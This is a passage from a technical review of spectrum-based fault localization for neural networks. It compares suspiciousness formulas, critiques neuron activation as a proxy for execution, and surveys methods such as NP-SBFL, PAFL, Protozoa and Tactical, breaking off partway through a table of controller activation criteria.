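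The result also depends on which neurons are eligible. When Hashemifar and colleagues scored only critical neurons, Ochiai reduced accuracy more than Tarantula in 10 of 18 comparisons. When they also excited the chosen neurons layer by layer, it did so in 13. A formula that works well with one definition of activity may therefore not be the best choice with another.

Lyu and colleagues used a more direct measure. They planted faults in controllers and checked how many of the faulty neurons each formula returned. Over 2,788 faulty controllers and eight definitions of activity, the order from best to worst was:

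1. Tarantula
2. Jaccard
3. Ochiai
4. D* with exponent 2
5. Kulczynski2
6. D* with exponent 3
7. Op2

Without D*, which Naish and colleagues' model did not include, this order is the exact reverse of the order on the model program. With D* included, it matches the break-even column of the example, except that Kulczynski2 and D* with exponent 3 change places. The formulas that did best were those in which one extra failing test outweighs the fewest passing tests. Lyu and colleagues similarly attribute Op2's last place to the great weight it gives to a_f, and suggest that activity in passing tests is important evidence in neural networks.

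They did not test this explanation separately. About 85% of the controllers had two or three planted faults, which already violates Op2's assumption of a single fault, and the comparison does not separate these controllers from those with one fault. Op2 may therefore have done badly because there were several faults, because a faulty neuron need not be active in every failing run, or for both reasons.

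It is also uncertain how many more of the planted faults Tarantula found than the other six formulas. Lyu and colleagues report a "medium" effect against each of them, but their medium category covers any standardised difference from 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.2 is usually considered a small effect. They also don't report an average result for each formula.

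## Does an active neuron mean what an executed statement means?

SBFL relies on the fact that a statement cannot affect a test that skips it. If an inactive neuron can affect the network's answer, even the best formula may produce a misleading ranking.

### Silent neurons

A network computes every neuron on every input. Eniser and colleagues themselves note that a network's behaviour has little to do with the control flow of the software that implements it. Written as code, a ReLU neuron with two inputs looks like this:

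```
n1   z = w1 * x1 + w2 * x2 + b
n2   output = 0
n3   if z > 0:
n4       output = z
```

Every test executes n1, the line with the weights. Ordinary SBFL would therefore give n1 a Tarantula score of 0.50 in every neuron, so it could not rank the neurons. DeepFault ranks them by recording only whether a test reaches n4.

For ReLU, there is a good reason to treat an inactive neuron like a skipped statement. If a test image doesn't activate n4, the neuron outputs 0 and adds nothing to the sums in the next layer. Deleting it would not change the network's answer for that image, just as deleting a skipped statement would not change the result of a test.

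The justification does not extend to all activation functions. Two older ones are sigmoid, with outputs between 0 and 1, and tanh, with outputs between −1 and 1. The table shows what a neuron with z = −3 contributes to a neuron in the next layer through a weight of 2.

| Activation function | Output | Active at threshold 0? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | no | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | −0.03 | no | −0.06 |
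| Sigmoid | 0.05 | yes | 0.09 |
| Tanh | −0.995 | no | −1.99 |

With tanh, an inactive neuron can influence the next layer as strongly as an active one. With sigmoid, all neurons are active on every image at threshold 0, so they have the same hit spectrum.

Even with ReLU, an inactive neuron can cause a mistake. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the output neuron for 4 has the value 2.1 and the one for 9 has 2.3, so the network answers 9. A hidden neuron that should detect the open top of the 4 outputs 0 because its bias is too low. If it output 1 and had a weight of 0.5 into the output neuron for 4, it would raise that neuron's value from 2.1 to 2.6 and correct the answer.

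Now suppose this neuron is silent in all 10 failing tests and active in 80 of the 90 passing ones. Its a_f is 0, so Tarantula, Ochiai, D*, Jaccard, Kulczynski2 and Barinel all give it 0, their lowest possible score. Op2 gives it −0.88, lower than it gives a neuron that is never active. If silence counted as involvement instead, its Tarantula score would be 0.90.

Programs have a similar problem with missing or wrongly skipped code, but the failing test has at least executed the condition that caused the skip. Among neurons, n3 corresponds to that condition and n1 has the faulty weights, and DeepFault records neither. When a repair only adds lines, Prenner and Robbes label the closest previous line as faulty. This convention is useful for code because tests that reach the gap have usually executed the line before it, but the neurons in a layer have no such order.

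Hashemifar and colleagues list "dead nodes", where most of the network is inactive, among the typical symptoms of a badly trained network. Possible causes include an unsuitable learning rate (the size of the steps in training), a large negative bias and poor initial weights. Most formulas cannot give a high score to a neuron that is never active.

Lyu and colleagues tested a related idea on neural network controllers. Two of their definitions count a neuron as active when its output falls over time. They found fewer planted faults with these than with the matching definitions for rising outputs, and concluded that a neuron becomes less influential as its output falls. This somewhat supports looking at high outputs. But a neuron's output can fall without the neuron going silent, and the experiment does not separate faults that silence a neuron from faults that make it too active.

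### Sensitivity to the threshold

Moving the threshold changes a neuron's score, and it can also reverse the order of two neurons. Here are the outputs of two invented neurons, G and H, in four failing and six passing tests:

| Neuron | Failing tests | Passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.6 |
| H | 0, 0.9, 1.5, 2.0 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 |

Three thresholds give these Ochiai scores:

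| Threshold | G: a_f, a_p | G: Ochiai | H: a_f, a_p | H: Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1 | 0.89 | 3, 5 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.35 | 3, 1 | 0.75 |

G ranks first at the two lower thresholds and H ranks first at the highest. The order also reverses under Tarantula. Nothing in the data favours either ranking. G is weakly active in all the failing tests, while H is strongly active in most of them and weakly active in most of the passing ones.

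Another problem with thresholds above 0 is that they depend on an arbitrary scale. With ReLU or leaky ReLU, multiplying G's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 triples G's outputs but leaves its contributions to the next layer unchanged, so the network gives the same answers. G's outputs in the failing tests become 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.7, all above 0.5. Its Ochiai score at that threshold rises from 0.35 to 0.89, and it overtakes H. At threshold 0 the rescaling makes no difference, because multiplying an output by a positive number never changes its sign.

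*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) rescales each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 before applying a threshold. This makes layers easier to compare, but tripling G's outputs would still change its position relative to the other neurons in its layer. The number of active neurons also still depends heavily on the threshold. Across eight networks, the original test images activated an average of 85.6% of the neurons at threshold 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. At the highest threshold, SBFL would have hardly any active neurons to rank.

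Lyu and colleagues compared thresholds set 0%, 5% and 10% of the way from the lowest neuron output to the highest, using 716 controllers with planted faults. The lowest threshold worked best for all four of their threshold-based definitions of activity. They had expected high thresholds to leave too few active neurons. In a ReLU network, where the lowest output is normally 0, their best setting amounts to a threshold of 0.

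These results and the argument about scale both favour a threshold of 0 for ReLU networks. There is less evidence for other networks. Lyu and colleagues could compare settings because they knew which neurons were faulty, but a developer with a real network doesn't know this and so can't tune the threshold the same way.

SBFL ignores how many times a test runs a statement, just as it ignores the size of a neuron's output. Execution counts may help locate faults. Prenner and Robbes trained a model on features that included these counts and data from neighbouring lines. It ranked a faulty line first in 56.4% of their contest programs, compared with 23.4% for Ochiai. But the model had also learned from more than 20,000 known bugs, so the counts alone do not explain the gain.

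### Correlation and cause

Because the scores measure correlation, a neuron can get a high one without contributing to any mistake.

In one example, a network classifies 100 images of the digit 4, of which 20 are blurred. It misclassifies eight of the blurred images and two of the sharp ones. One neuron responds to blur and has no effect on the answer. Another, the "misleading neuron", pushes the answer towards 9. The table shows how many images of each kind activate each neuron.

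| Neuron | Blurred, fail (of 8) | Blurred, pass (of 12) | Sharp, fail (of 2) | Sharp, pass (of 78) | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur neuron | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Misleading neuron | 6 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 0.73 |

The harmless blur neuron ranks higher because blur is a confounder. Blur causes both the neuron's activity and many of the failures, so the two are correlated though neither causes the other. The neuron would get the same score even if it prevented some mistakes.

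When the blurred images are analysed separately, the blur neuron is active in every test, failing or passing, and its score drops to a neutral 0.50. The misleading neuron scores 0.75 among the blurred images and 0.66 among the sharp ones.

The same criticism applies to SBFL for programs. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021) point out that most statistical fault localization methods measure correlation, so confounding distorts their scores. Suppose a branch contains a faulty statement followed by a correct one that runs only under a further condition. Any test that runs the correct statement has also run the faulty one, so the correct statement looks suspicious. But among tests that enter the branch, the failure rate is the same whether or not the correct statement runs.

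Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) turned this kind of comparison into a general method. They treat running a statement as a medical study treats taking a drug, and ask how much it changes the chance of failure when other relevant conditions stay the same. They choose those conditions using Judea Pearl's back-door criterion, which uses a diagram of causes and effects to identify a set of variables to hold constant so that common causes do not bias the estimate. For a program, the diagram is its dependence graph, which links each statement to the statements that control whether it runs or supply its data. A linear model then estimates the effect of running the statement. Baah and colleagues found that this significantly improved fault localization.

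The method needs suitable tests. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold, in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*, describe two common problems:

- Lack of balance: the tests that run a statement differ in other ways from the tests that do not.
- Lack of overlap: in some groups of otherwise similar tests, either all of them run the statement or none do.

The blur neuron is an extreme case of the second problem. It is active on every blurred image and on no sharp one, so the test results cannot separate its effect from the effect of blur. Its score of 0.50 among the blurred images means there is no evidence either way.

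The problem is worse in neural networks, even though their wiring provides a complete causal diagram. The previous layer's outputs fully determine whether a neuron is active, so holding them all constant would leave no variation in its activity to compare. An analyst can instead hold something coarser constant, such as the class of the image. An experimenter can also change the neuron's output directly and rerun the network, which is closer to a real test of cause and effect than counting activations.

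DeepFault analyzes each class separately, which adjusts for one confounder, the correct class. Data from Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest this adjustment is needed, because some digits activate more neurons than others. They ranked the ten digits by how many neurons 100 images of each digit activated in an MNIST network, and repeated the ranking at ten thresholds. The digit 8 had an average rank of 2.1, close to the top, while 6 had an average rank of 8.6.

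However, separating the classes doesn't separate images by blur, stroke thickness or slant in the example, because all 100 images are 4s. A developer could divide the images further, but would have to know which features matter and label the images for them. Each digit already has few failures, so the smaller groups would soon have too few to be useful.

A fault can also affect activity elsewhere. *Reducing confounding bias in predicate-level statistical debugging metrics* (2012) addresses this in programs as failure flow bias. Lyu and colleagues guard against it in controllers by counting activity in a failing run only until the system first violates its specification, for example by getting too close to the car ahead. This excludes activity caused by the violation. It doesn't rule out common causes, such as hard braking by the car ahead, which could both activate a neuron and make a violation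 more likely. It also introduces an imbalance, because passing runs count in full and give a neuron more time to become active.

### What counts as a faulty neuron

In *DeepFD*, Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022) doubt that a misclassification necessarily indicates a fault, as do Sohn and colleagues. Hashemifar and colleagues agree, although their own method also starts from misclassified images. If an image has the wrong label, even a correct answer counts as a failing test.

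The objection is weaker for the controllers. Each controller met its specification in all 100 tests before Lyu and colleagues planted faults in it, so the later failures must come from the changed weights. A classifier with 95% accuracy has no earlier version that passed every test.

Cao and colleagues also object that a developer cannot act on a list of faulty neurons. In their view, the real cause often lies in the program that trains the network, and adjusting the trained weights may hide it. Their example is a program from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow that trains a network with four hidden neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network's accuracy stays at about 50%. The program's faults are an unsuitable learning rate, an unsuitable cost function and too few rounds of training.

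A ranking of the four neurons would not reveal any of these faults. The hidden neurons use sigmoid, so at threshold 0 all four would be active on every input and tie.

Cao and colleagues instead propose DeepFD, a tool that monitors training. It records 20 kinds of data, such as the value of the cost function, and summarises them in 160 features. Classifiers then predict which of five common settings are wrong, and the tool finds the lines of code that define those settings. For the "exclusive or" program, it reported all three faults and also the choice of activation function. After the repairs, the network reached 100% accuracy. On 58 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, DeepFD identified the faults in 52% of cases and located them in 42%, compared with 27% and 23% for the best earlier tools.

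A list of neurons can still be useful to a repair tool, which can search for better weights without an explanation of the original mistake. Lyu and colleagues use their lists this way. This approach may also be the only option for someone who has a trained network but not the data or code that produced it. Cao and colleagues' objection is strong for a developer who can retrain the network.

There may also be no single faulty neuron. In the earlier example, the output neurons for 4 and 9 had values of 2.1 and 2.3. Suppose one hidden neuron has an output of 1.0 and another has 0.5. Adding 0.3 to the first neuron's weight into the output for 4 raises 2.1 to 2.4. Subtracting 0.6 from the second neuron's weight into the output for 9 lowers 2.3 to 2.0. Either change corrects the answer, as would many others. These changes would affect other images differently, so a developer might call a neuron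 faulty if changing it corrects many mistakes and causes few new ones. Several neurons may meet that standard, and a hit spectrum does not measure whether they do. A neuron may also respond to several unrelated features, and be helpful on some images and harmful on others.

Training programs have the same ambiguity. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, tested DeepFD and three other tools on real and artificial faults. When only one known repair per program counted as correct, the best tool found 31% of the faults on average. The researchers then searched for other repairs by changing settings and training each version ten times, and accepted any version that was about as accurate as the known repair, or better. When these repairs also counted as correct, DeepFD's average rose to 61%. An experiment that accepts only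 one repair can therefore greatly underestimate a tool's performance.

Lyu and colleagues define a faulty neuron as one tuned badly enough to make the whole system fail. Planting faults makes this definition usable because the experimenter knows which weights changed. But adjusting other neurons might compensate for the same fault, and a method that identified those neurons would get no credit.

### Evidence from neuron coverage

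Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. It is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute, and it uses the same yes-or-no definition of activity as DeepFault. Several testing tools generate images to increase neuron coverage, on the assumption that such images will expose more mistakes.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this assumption on six image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They took two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that the network gets it wrong, and added a term that favours spreading activity over more neurons. They varied the weight of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 sets of 100 images. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the weight rose from 0 to 100,000.

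They then measured the correlation between coverage and the share of images the network got wrong. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

Both strong positive correlations came from the same network and attack, for which the correlation was −0.67 at threshold 0, 0.76 at 0.2, 0.75 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.75. Depending on the threshold, one could conclude from the same kind of experiment that activating more neurons exposes mistakes, hides them or makes no difference.

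The differences between digits also affected the generated tests. In another experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 correctly classified MNIST images, 30 of each digit, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8, the digit that had activated the most neurons before the changes.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that improving coverage does not make networks more robust. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that high-coverage tests found mistakes mainly because the tools searched for adversarial images, and little because of the coverage itself. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues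 retrained networks on images from a coverage-driven tool. The networks' quality did not rise in step with coverage, according to a summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

These results do not settle whether SBFL works on neurons. Coverage describes a whole set of tests, whereas a suspiciousness score compares one neuron's activity in failing and passing tests, so some scores could be informative even if coverage is not. This may already be the case for programs, where SBFL ranks faulty statements better than chance. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that code coverage may not correlate with finding defects. They also stress that they do not consider neuron coverage useless, only a poor target for generating tests. The studies do weaken one argument for SBFL on neurons, that activation must be meaningful because it resembles execution.

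### The case for activation as a proxy

Lyu and colleagues write that networks have no "crisp notion" of involvement like the execution of a statement, and they call activation a heuristic measure. Their definitions of activity are proxies for a neuron's involvement in a decision, and they test which ones work best in experiments.

This defence is reasonable, because a proxy can be useful without a sound theory behind it, as long as the neurons it selects are faulty more often than others. But the evidence must then come from experiments, which test only the kinds of faults they include. A planted fault that makes a neuron too active should be much easier to find than one that silences it, so a formula could do well on average and still miss every silenced neuron.

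## What can be counted instead of a neuron being active?

An SBFL formula needs a yes or no for every element in every test. DeepFault records whether each neuron was active, but an active neuron may have no effect on the answer, like the blur neuron in the earlier example. Later methods keep the formulas but count something else. One records whether a neuron contributed to the answer, and another records whether the network passed through a certain sequence of internal states. Two others score pixels or regions of space instead of neurons.

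### Dividing the answer among the neurons

Hashemifar and colleagues' neural pathway method, NP-SBFL, scores a neuron only on images for which that neuron contributed substantially to the network's answer. It measures this contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and co-authors introduced in 2015 to show which pixels a classifier's decision depends on.

LRP starts from the value of the output neuron and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer, in proportion to what each one added to the sum. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, back to the input. In the basic rule, the relevance R of neuron i is:

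```
R_i = sum over all neurons j in the next layer of
          (x_i · w_ij / total input to j) · R_j
```

Here x_i is the output of neuron i, w_ij is its weight into neuron j, and the total input to j is the sum of x_i w_ij over all neurons in i's layer. Without biases, the relevance in every layer adds up to the value of the output neuron.

For example, suppose the network answers 9, the output neuron for 9 has the value 2.0, and the last hidden layer has five ReLU neurons:

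| Neuron | Output | Weight into the output neuron | Relevance | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | yes |
| h2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| h3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | no |
| h4 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | no |
| h5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | no |

A neuron one layer further back has an output of 1 and weights of 0.5 into h1, 0.2 into h2 and 0 into the rest. It supplied a quarter of h1's total input of 2.0 and a fifth of h2's total input of 1.0. Its relevance is therefore 0.25 · 1.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.46.

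### Critical neurons and pathways

The last column of the table shows which neurons are critical. In each layer, NP-SBFL treats as critical the smallest set of neurons whose combined relevance exceeds a fraction alpha of the total. Hashemifar and colleagues set alpha to 0.7, so the combined relevance in the example must exceed 1.4. The relevance of h1 alone is too small, but h1 and h2 together have 2.0. A smaller alpha would make fewer neurons critical.

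This definition has two advantages over activity. A neuron with outgoing weights close to zero gets almost no relevance, so the harmless blur neuron would probably never be critical. Relevance also doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's output, because the rescaling described earlier leaves every product x_i · w_ij in the next layer unchanged.

LRP does not solve the problem of silent neurons. h5 has the largest weight in the table, but its relevance is 0 because its output is 0. NP-SBFL will therefore not flag h5 as suspicious, even if it should have responded to the image. Relevance also only approximates a neuron's causal effect. Removing h2 would lower the output by exactly 0.8, but removing a neuron in an earlier layer can switch later ReLU neurons on or off, with effects that its relevance does not predict.

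NP-SBFL computes the four counts for the critical neurons only, and the top k of every layer form its suspicious pathway. In the MNIST network with eight layers of 20 neurons, k = 10 gives a pathway of 80 neurons, half of the hidden neurons, whereas DeepFault would return 10. "Pathway" is also an overstatement, because the method chooses the neurons in each layer independently and never checks whether they were critical for the same images or whether strong weights connect them.

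To test a pathway, Hashemifar and colleagues alter correctly classified images so that they excite its neurons. Exciting a neuron in a late layer can switch off a chosen neuron in an earlier one, so they work through the layers in order, a technique they call multi-stage gradient ascent. At each layer, they change the pixels to minimise this cost:

```
− activity in the current layer
− activity in all earlier layers
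+ differences between the current layer's activity and each earlier layer's
```

"Activity" here refers only to the chosen neurons. The first two terms reward high activity, and the third discourages the search from raising activity in one layer while lowering it in another. After each step, the search brings the pixel values back into the valid range.

### How the formulas collapse

The definition of a critical neuron has a consequence that Hashemifar and colleagues don't discuss. A critical neuron has positive relevance, and under the basic LRP rule a neuron with an output of 0 has no relevance. With ReLU and a threshold of 0, every critical neuron is therefore active. The method's pseudocode adds to a neuron's counts only when the neuron is critical, so n_f and n_p are always 0. For each neuron, F shrinks to a_f and P to a_p, and the three formulas used in NP-SBFL become:

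```
Barinel   = a_f / (a_f + a_p)
Ochiai    = a_f / √(a_f · (a_f + a_p)) = √Barinel
Tarantula = (a_f / a_f) / (a_f / a_f + a_p / a_p) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5
```

Taking square roots doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so Ochiai and Barinel must give the same ranking. Tarantula gives a score of 0.5 to every neuron that was critical for at least one misclassified image and at least one correctly classified image.

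The neurons A, B and C from the comparison of formulas show the effect. Suppose each was critical in exactly the tests in which it was active, with 10 failing and 90 passing tests in all:

| Neuron | a_f | a_p | Ochiai, all tests | Ochiai, critical only | Barinel | Tarantula, all tests | Tarantula, critical only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
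| B | 10 | 81 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |

Under Ochiai, C moves from second place to first, although it was critical in only two of the ten failing tests. Ochiai now ignores reach and ranks by purity alone, as Tarantula does in DeepFault. Like Tarantula, it also tends to give perfect scores by chance, here to neurons that are rarely critical.

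Tarantula can no longer separate A from B. For C, it divides zero by zero, though an implementation that adds a small constant to the denominators would give it a score of 1. With thousands of images per class, most neurons that are ever critical should be critical for at least one right and one wrong answer, and so tie at 0.5. The way the program sorts equal scores then determines which of them enter the top k. Yet Hashemifar and colleagues report their highest fault detection rate for NP-SBFL with Tarantula.

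The derivation would explain why Barinel's accuracy for NP-SBFL matches Ochiai's in 31 of 36 cases. The other five differ by at most about two percentage points, which different handling of ties could explain. Hashemifar and colleagues also observe that Ochiai and Barinel often select the same neurons but give them different scores, as they would if one score were the square root of the other.

The paper's prose description of the method allows another reading. It defines n_f and n_p as cases in which an image leaves the neuron "uncovered", which could include images for which the neuron wasn't critical. F and P would then be the same for all neurons, and Barinel would have to match Tarantula, as it does in DeepFault. The two don't match in any of the 36 cases, so the accuracy figures fit the pseudocode better than this reading.

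Hashemifar and colleagues also measured how often the altered images activated the chosen pathway, and these figures fit less well. With k = 30 and ordinary gradient ascent, the smallest CIFAR-10 network classified 65.49% of the altered images correctly with either formula, but the pathway activation rate was 65.8% with Ochiai and 0.12% with Barinel. Identical lists of neurons should give identical rates, so the two sets of results can hardly come from the same lists.

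If the derivation holds, NP-SBFL discards the evidence that n_f normally provides, because it leaves out of a neuron's counts the wrong answers to which that neuron contributed little. Counting these in n_f, and the right answers to which the neuron contributed little in n_p, would restore the difference between Ochiai and Barinel and let Tarantula rank the neurons again. Relevance would still be used to determine which neurons contributed to an answer.

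### Sequences of states in recurrent networks

NP-SBFL does not support recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one item at a time, such as the words of a film review, and update an internal state after each item. The same neuron may be active after the third word and inactive after the fourth, so a single flag per test does not record when it was active or what came before.

In *PAFL*, Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues (2023) score sequences of states instead. They first convert the RNN into a probabilistic finite automaton, a simpler model with a limited number of states and a probability for each move between states. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) describes one way to extract such a model, which combines a method for learning the probabilities with clustering, where similar internal states of the network are grouped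 so that each group can become one state of the automaton.

Each test then follows a path through the automaton. PAFL breaks the path into n-grams, a term from language processing for runs of n consecutive items, and uses them as the elements to score. The following invented example has three states and five tests:

| Test | Path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 2, 1 | fail |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3, 2 | fail |
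| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | pass |
| 4 | 2, 1, 3, 3 | pass |
| 5 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | pass |

Every test visits all three states, so each state on its own gets a neutral Tarantula score of 0.50. Moves between states are more informative. The move from 3 to 2 occurs in both failing tests and no passing one, so it scores 1.00. The move from 1 to 3 occurs in both failing tests and one passing test, so it scores 0.75. The move from 2 to 3 occurs only in passing tests and scores 0.

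Longer sequences can capture more context, but each one occurs in fewer tests. With three states, there are nine possible sequences of length two and 243 of length five, so a long sequence may get a perfect score because its only occurrence is in a failing test.

Ishimoto and colleagues also rate whole data samples by their average n-gram suspiciousness. In the example, a new sample with the path 2, 1, 3, 2 contains pairs that score 0.60, 0.75 and 1.00, for an average of 0.78. They tested this score on eight public datasets and three kinds of RNN. It identified faulty parts when n was greater than one, so the order of states mattered. In 66.74% of the experimental settings, it was better than existing fault localization at picking out samples related to misbehaviour.

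*Fault Localization for RNNs Based on Probabilistic Automata and n-grams* (2022), an earlier technical report from the same group, compares PAFL's sample selection with random selection. On two difficult datasets, the samples PAFL selected were harder for the RNN to predict than randomly selected ones in 83% of the settings.

These comparisons test whether the scores can find inputs that the network handles badly. Finding them helps in choosing what to test or label next, but it is weaker evidence that the network is faulty at the highlighted place. A sequence of states in the automaton doesn't correspond to any particular weight, so a developer still has to work back from the sequence to the neurons to repair the network. The automaton is also an approximation, and if one of its states groups internal states of the network that have different effects, it could hide the difference between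 failing and passing runs.

### Pixels and regions of space

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) applies the formulas to the pixels of a single image. Its tool, Protozoa, makes many copies of the image and hides a random selection of pixels in each by setting them to the background colour. A copy passes if the network gives the same answer as for the original image, whether or not that answer is correct. For each pixel, the four counts are the numbers of passing and failing copies in which it was visible or hidden.

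Protozoa needs a balance of passes and failures, so it hides slightly fewer pixels in the next copy if the network's answer changes and slightly more if the answer stays the same. After ranking the pixels, it starts with a blank image and restores them in order until the network gives the original answer again. The restored pixels, about 10% of most images, are its explanation of that answer.

The printed definitions seem to reverse the ranking. If the answer depends on a pixel, hiding that pixel tends to change the answer, so the pixel is mostly visible in passing copies and should get a low score under these definitions. Swapping passing and failing copies in the definitions would put the important pixels first.

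Protozoa hides pixels at random, which avoids the confounding that affects neuron scores. The choice doesn't depend on any property of the image, such as blur, so a consistent difference between the copies is evidence that the pixel affects the answer.

In VoxelSBFL, Kanwal and colleagues' method for robot arms, a run covers a cube of the workspace if the tool's tip is recorded inside it at least once, however long it stays there. Like Protozoa, the method needs no access to the network's neurons or weights. Kanwal and colleagues compared 34 formulas on 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object, using four models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Harmonic Mean and Rogot2 tied for first place, both with the area of 0.704 mentioned earlier, while the best of eight measures based on the robot's actions and movements reached 0.655. Smaller cubes locate a problem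 more precisely, but each has fewer visits to learn from.

When pixels or cubes are counted, the score describes the input or the scene rather than a part of the network, so a high-scoring cube contains nothing to repair. Robots may fail there because the object is hard to reach, because the camera's view is blocked, or because the training data included few movements through that region. Kanwal and colleagues suggest using the map to decide which parts of a failed run to inspect and where to collect more training demonstrations. The map also depends on the task. Its scores separated failures from successes less well when the researchers applied a map from the picking task to a task in which the robot moves one object near another.

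## How are neurons scored in a controller, where no single output is right or wrong?

A neural network controller outputs a long series of commands, and only the behaviour of the whole physical system shows whether they were good enough. Two related methods adapt SBFL to this case. Tactical, by Lyu and colleagues, scores neurons by how their outputs behave before something goes wrong. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores individual weights by how much they influence each command.

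### Why a command has no correct label

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. At every time step, the controller reads the speeds and positions of both cars and outputs an acceleration, which is negative for braking. In Lyu and colleagues' example, the distance between the cars must stay at 10 or more throughout the run.

Whether a controller's command is right or wrong can depend on the commands that follow it. Suppose a controlled car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car moving at a steady 20, and must stay at least 10 metres behind it. If the controlled car never brakes, the distance falls below 10 metres after 6 seconds. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it can start as late as 4.75 seconds and still keep that distance. A command not to brake at 3 seconds is harmless if the controller brakes soon afterwards, but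 helps cause a violation if it doesn't.

The tests have to run the network and the car together, usually in simulation, because each command changes the car's speed and position, which are part of the network's next input.

Sometimes there is a reference for each command. For SpectAcle, Lyu and colleagues trained their cruise control networks to imitate a conventional controller that never violated the requirement on the training signals. One could compare each of a network's commands with the conventional controller's command in the same situation. But a different command isn't necessarily a mistake, since braking at 3 seconds and braking at 4 can both keep the car at a safe distance.

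### When a run fails

Both methods take the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on values that change over time. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually", each with a time interval. The cruise control requirement becomes:

```
always, from 0 to T:  distance ≥ 10
```

T is the length of the run. A run counts as a passing test if it meets the requirement and a failing test otherwise. STL can also measure the margin, which here is the smallest distance in the run minus 10. The hit spectrum doesn't include the margin, so a run in which the distance briefly falls to 9.9 counts as much as a collision.

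The methods also need the time at which the violation starts, because only earlier commands can have caused it. They find this time with trace diagnostics, which identifies the time segments and variables that contribute to a violation. The technique comes from *Localizing Faults in Simulink/Stateflow Models with STL* (Bartocci, Ferrere and colleagues, 2018). Bartocci and colleagues debugged conventional control models by tracing those segments back to the model's internal states and transitions, which they then ranked with SBFL. Tracing dependencies would not narrow the search in a fully connected network, because every hidden neuron has a path to the command.

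In the example, the violation starts when the distance first drops below 10. The start is less obvious for one of the requirements in the experiments:

```
always, from 0 to 45:
    if distance < 12 + 1.4 · speed
    then eventually, within 5 seconds:  distance ≥ 12 + 1.4 · speed
```

Suppose the distance becomes too short at 20 seconds and is still too short at 25, when the time for recovery runs out. If the start were 20, the methods would ignore the five seconds of commands that failed to restore the distance, which are probably the most relevant. The SpectAcle paper describes the start as the time when the run is known to violate the requirement, which would be 25.

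### Tactical's eight activation criteria

Tactical gives each neuron one yes or no per run, as DeepFault does per image. The neuron's output changes during the run, so the user has to choose a criterion for what counts as active. Tactical then works as follows:

```
for each test:
    run the controller and the physical system together
    end = start of the violation, or T if there is none
    for each neuron:
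        active = the neuron met the criterion between 0 and end
        add 1 to a_f or n_f if the run failed, to a_p or n_p if it passed
score each neuron with an SBFL formula
return the neurons with the highest scores
```

There are eight criteria. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues first proposed them in *FalsifAI* (2023) as coverage measures, to guide a search for inputs that make a system violate its requirement. They fall into three groups, according to whether the output has to meet a condition at one instant, persist in meeting it, or change in a certain way. The formulas for instant activation and positive differential are:

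```
Instant activation:     output(t) > h  for some t between 0 and end

Positive differential:  output(t2) − output(t1) > h
                        for some t1 < t2 between 0 and end,
                        with t2 − t1 no longer than D
```

Here h is a threshold and D is the length of a time window. Under two other criteria, a neuron counts as active when its output is among the m highest in its layer.

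The following invented example applies all eight to a layer of three neurons, with outputs every half second:

| Neuron | 0 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Spike | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With h = 0.5, D = 1 second and m = 1, the criteria give:

| Group | Criterion | The neuron's output... | Fading | Spike | Rising |
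|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | Instant activation | is above h at some moment | yes | yes | no |
| Instant | Instant top-m | is among the m highest in the layer at some moment | yes | yes | no |
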